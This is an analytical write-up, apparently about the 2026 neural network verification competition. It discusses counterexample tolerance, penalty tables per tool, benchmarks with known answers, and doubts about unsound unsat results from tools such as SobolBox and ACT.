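This seems to have happened in the cruise-control benchmark. α,β-CROWN answered unsat on 34 of the 50 instances and sat on the other 16, while Vibecheck answered sat on 17. The two tools therefore disagreed on at least one instance, yet both got full points for it. Ladner and colleagues don't mention this case, but a counterexample that was correct only with tolerance would explain it.

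A real violation can also fall into this class. Suppose the small network had an extra output bias that raised its maximum to 1.00000003. The property y ≤ 1 would be false, but the output would round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The counterexample would be correct only with tolerance, and a tool that wrongly returned unsat would keep its points.

The organisers acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the boundary could change class if someone ran the network differently. Fixing the software versions makes the competition's verdicts reproducible, but what counts as a valid counterexample still depends on the software.

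The processor could still vary, because the check ran on the type of machine each team chose. The tolerance is also the same for every network, so it is much stricter for one with scores in the hundreds than for one with scores near 0.001.

### Who lost points

A correct sat or unsat answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The organisers then rescaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool got 100 and any tool with a negative total got zero. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 2,344 of a possible 2,400.

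Eight of the thirteen tools received penalties in the regular track:

| Tool | Penalties | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 penalties in safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, three others 4 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
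| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These figures combine wrong answers with missing counterexamples, so they don't show how many proofs were false.

Agate's penalties are the clearest case of a format problem. Its developer blames them partly on the bug in its counterexamples. In safeNLP, the sentence benchmark, the best tools found 662 violations and Agate received 661 penalties. Agate seems to have found almost every violation but lost 150 points each time because it reported the input incorrectly.

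The bug may not explain all of Agate's wrong answers. In ml4acopf, the power-grid benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 instances, which leaves at most seven with violations. Agate received 15 penalties there, so it must have reported violations in at least eight instances where α,β-CROWN proved there were none. Ladner and colleagues don't attribute any particular wrong answer to the parser's lack of support for strict inequalities, or any other tool's errors to parsing.

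NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances, but 86 penalties reduced its score for the benchmark to zero. If it had returned "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored about 89 points and finished third overall instead of fourth.

The organisers don't explain these penalties. Some of the inputs may have been just outside the allowed range. Attacks often push an input to the edge of that range, and the 32-bit floating-point number nearest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015. If 0.1 is an upper bound and the check is exact, an input rounded to that value fails. A NeuralSAT version from 2025 would not have been written with the 2026 rule in mind.

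### Benchmarks with known answers

The organisers can penalise a false unsat answer only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench help because their designers know at least some of the answers in advance.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, a new verifier from the University of Kent, solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances, half of which have violations. NNV and n2v found all 50 violations but proved nothing. SuperSimple solved 65 instances and received 14 penalties, which is surprising for a tool that combines a standard attack with established bounding methods.

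The 2026 version of SoundnessBench had 60 instances. Besides the ones with hidden counterexamples, it seems to have included true properties, since five tools each proved 14:

| Tool | Proved | Violations found | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

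CORA found none of the hidden counterexamples, but it didn't report those properties as true either, which is how a sound verifier should behave when its search fails. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found the most violations but finished behind Vibecheck because of its one penalty.

The hidden counterexamples are also becoming easier to find. Together, the two best tools found most of them, so the benchmark will need better-hidden ones to keep testing the strongest verifiers.

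The organisers plan to explore using known answers directly in the scoring. This would let them detect a false unsat answer in these benchmarks even when no other tool exposes it.

### Proofs that nobody could refute

SobolBox earned points for 204 unsat answers, although its sampling method makes them unsound. In cGAN, the road-scene benchmark, it earned points for nine unsat answers, one more than any other tool, but the method also led to two penalties. In four other benchmarks, it gained points without penalties.

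A more serious question concerns ACT's results on the vision-transformer benchmark. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, returned unsat for all 200 instances, in 0.8 to 1.5 seconds each. α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck proved 111, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance.

ACT's other results make it doubtful that it has a much better method for transformers. On CIFAR100, a benchmark of larger image classifiers, it proved 35 instances while α,β-CROWN proved 127. On the distribution-shift benchmark, it received penalties for seven of the eight instances with violations. In 2023, Marabou also gave unsound results for every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark.

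The benchmark is poorly suited to settling the matter. Its proposers removed almost all the images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. No other tool produced a counterexample in 2026, so ACT received the full 100 points. Scores are relative to the best tool, so ACT's result also reduced α,β-CROWN's score for the benchmark to 61.5.

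Vibecheck came second in both tracks. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool based on a language model. It had no penalties, which is strong evidence that its sat answers are correct, since the organisers ran every counterexample. For its 1,947 unsat answers in the regular track, the lack of penalties only means that no other tool refuted them.

### From 100 parameters to 138 million

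The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) in SAT ReLU to 138 million in VGGNet16, an image classifier. α,β-CROWN's results show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45 |
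| CIFAR100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The lattice networks can be very large but have only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input box into small pieces. VGGNet16 has far more inputs, but some of its queries let only one pixel change, while others let every pixel change. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 VGGNet16 instances in under 30 seconds each, and the other three took about 18 minutes each.

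The vision transformers are much smaller, but they contain operations such as softmax that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Their designers used few layers and changed the type of normalisation to make verification easier.

The traffic-sign results had fewer penalties than in 2023, when four tools received nine in total. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found 36 violations, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one, all without penalties. As in 2023, no tool proved any instance robust.
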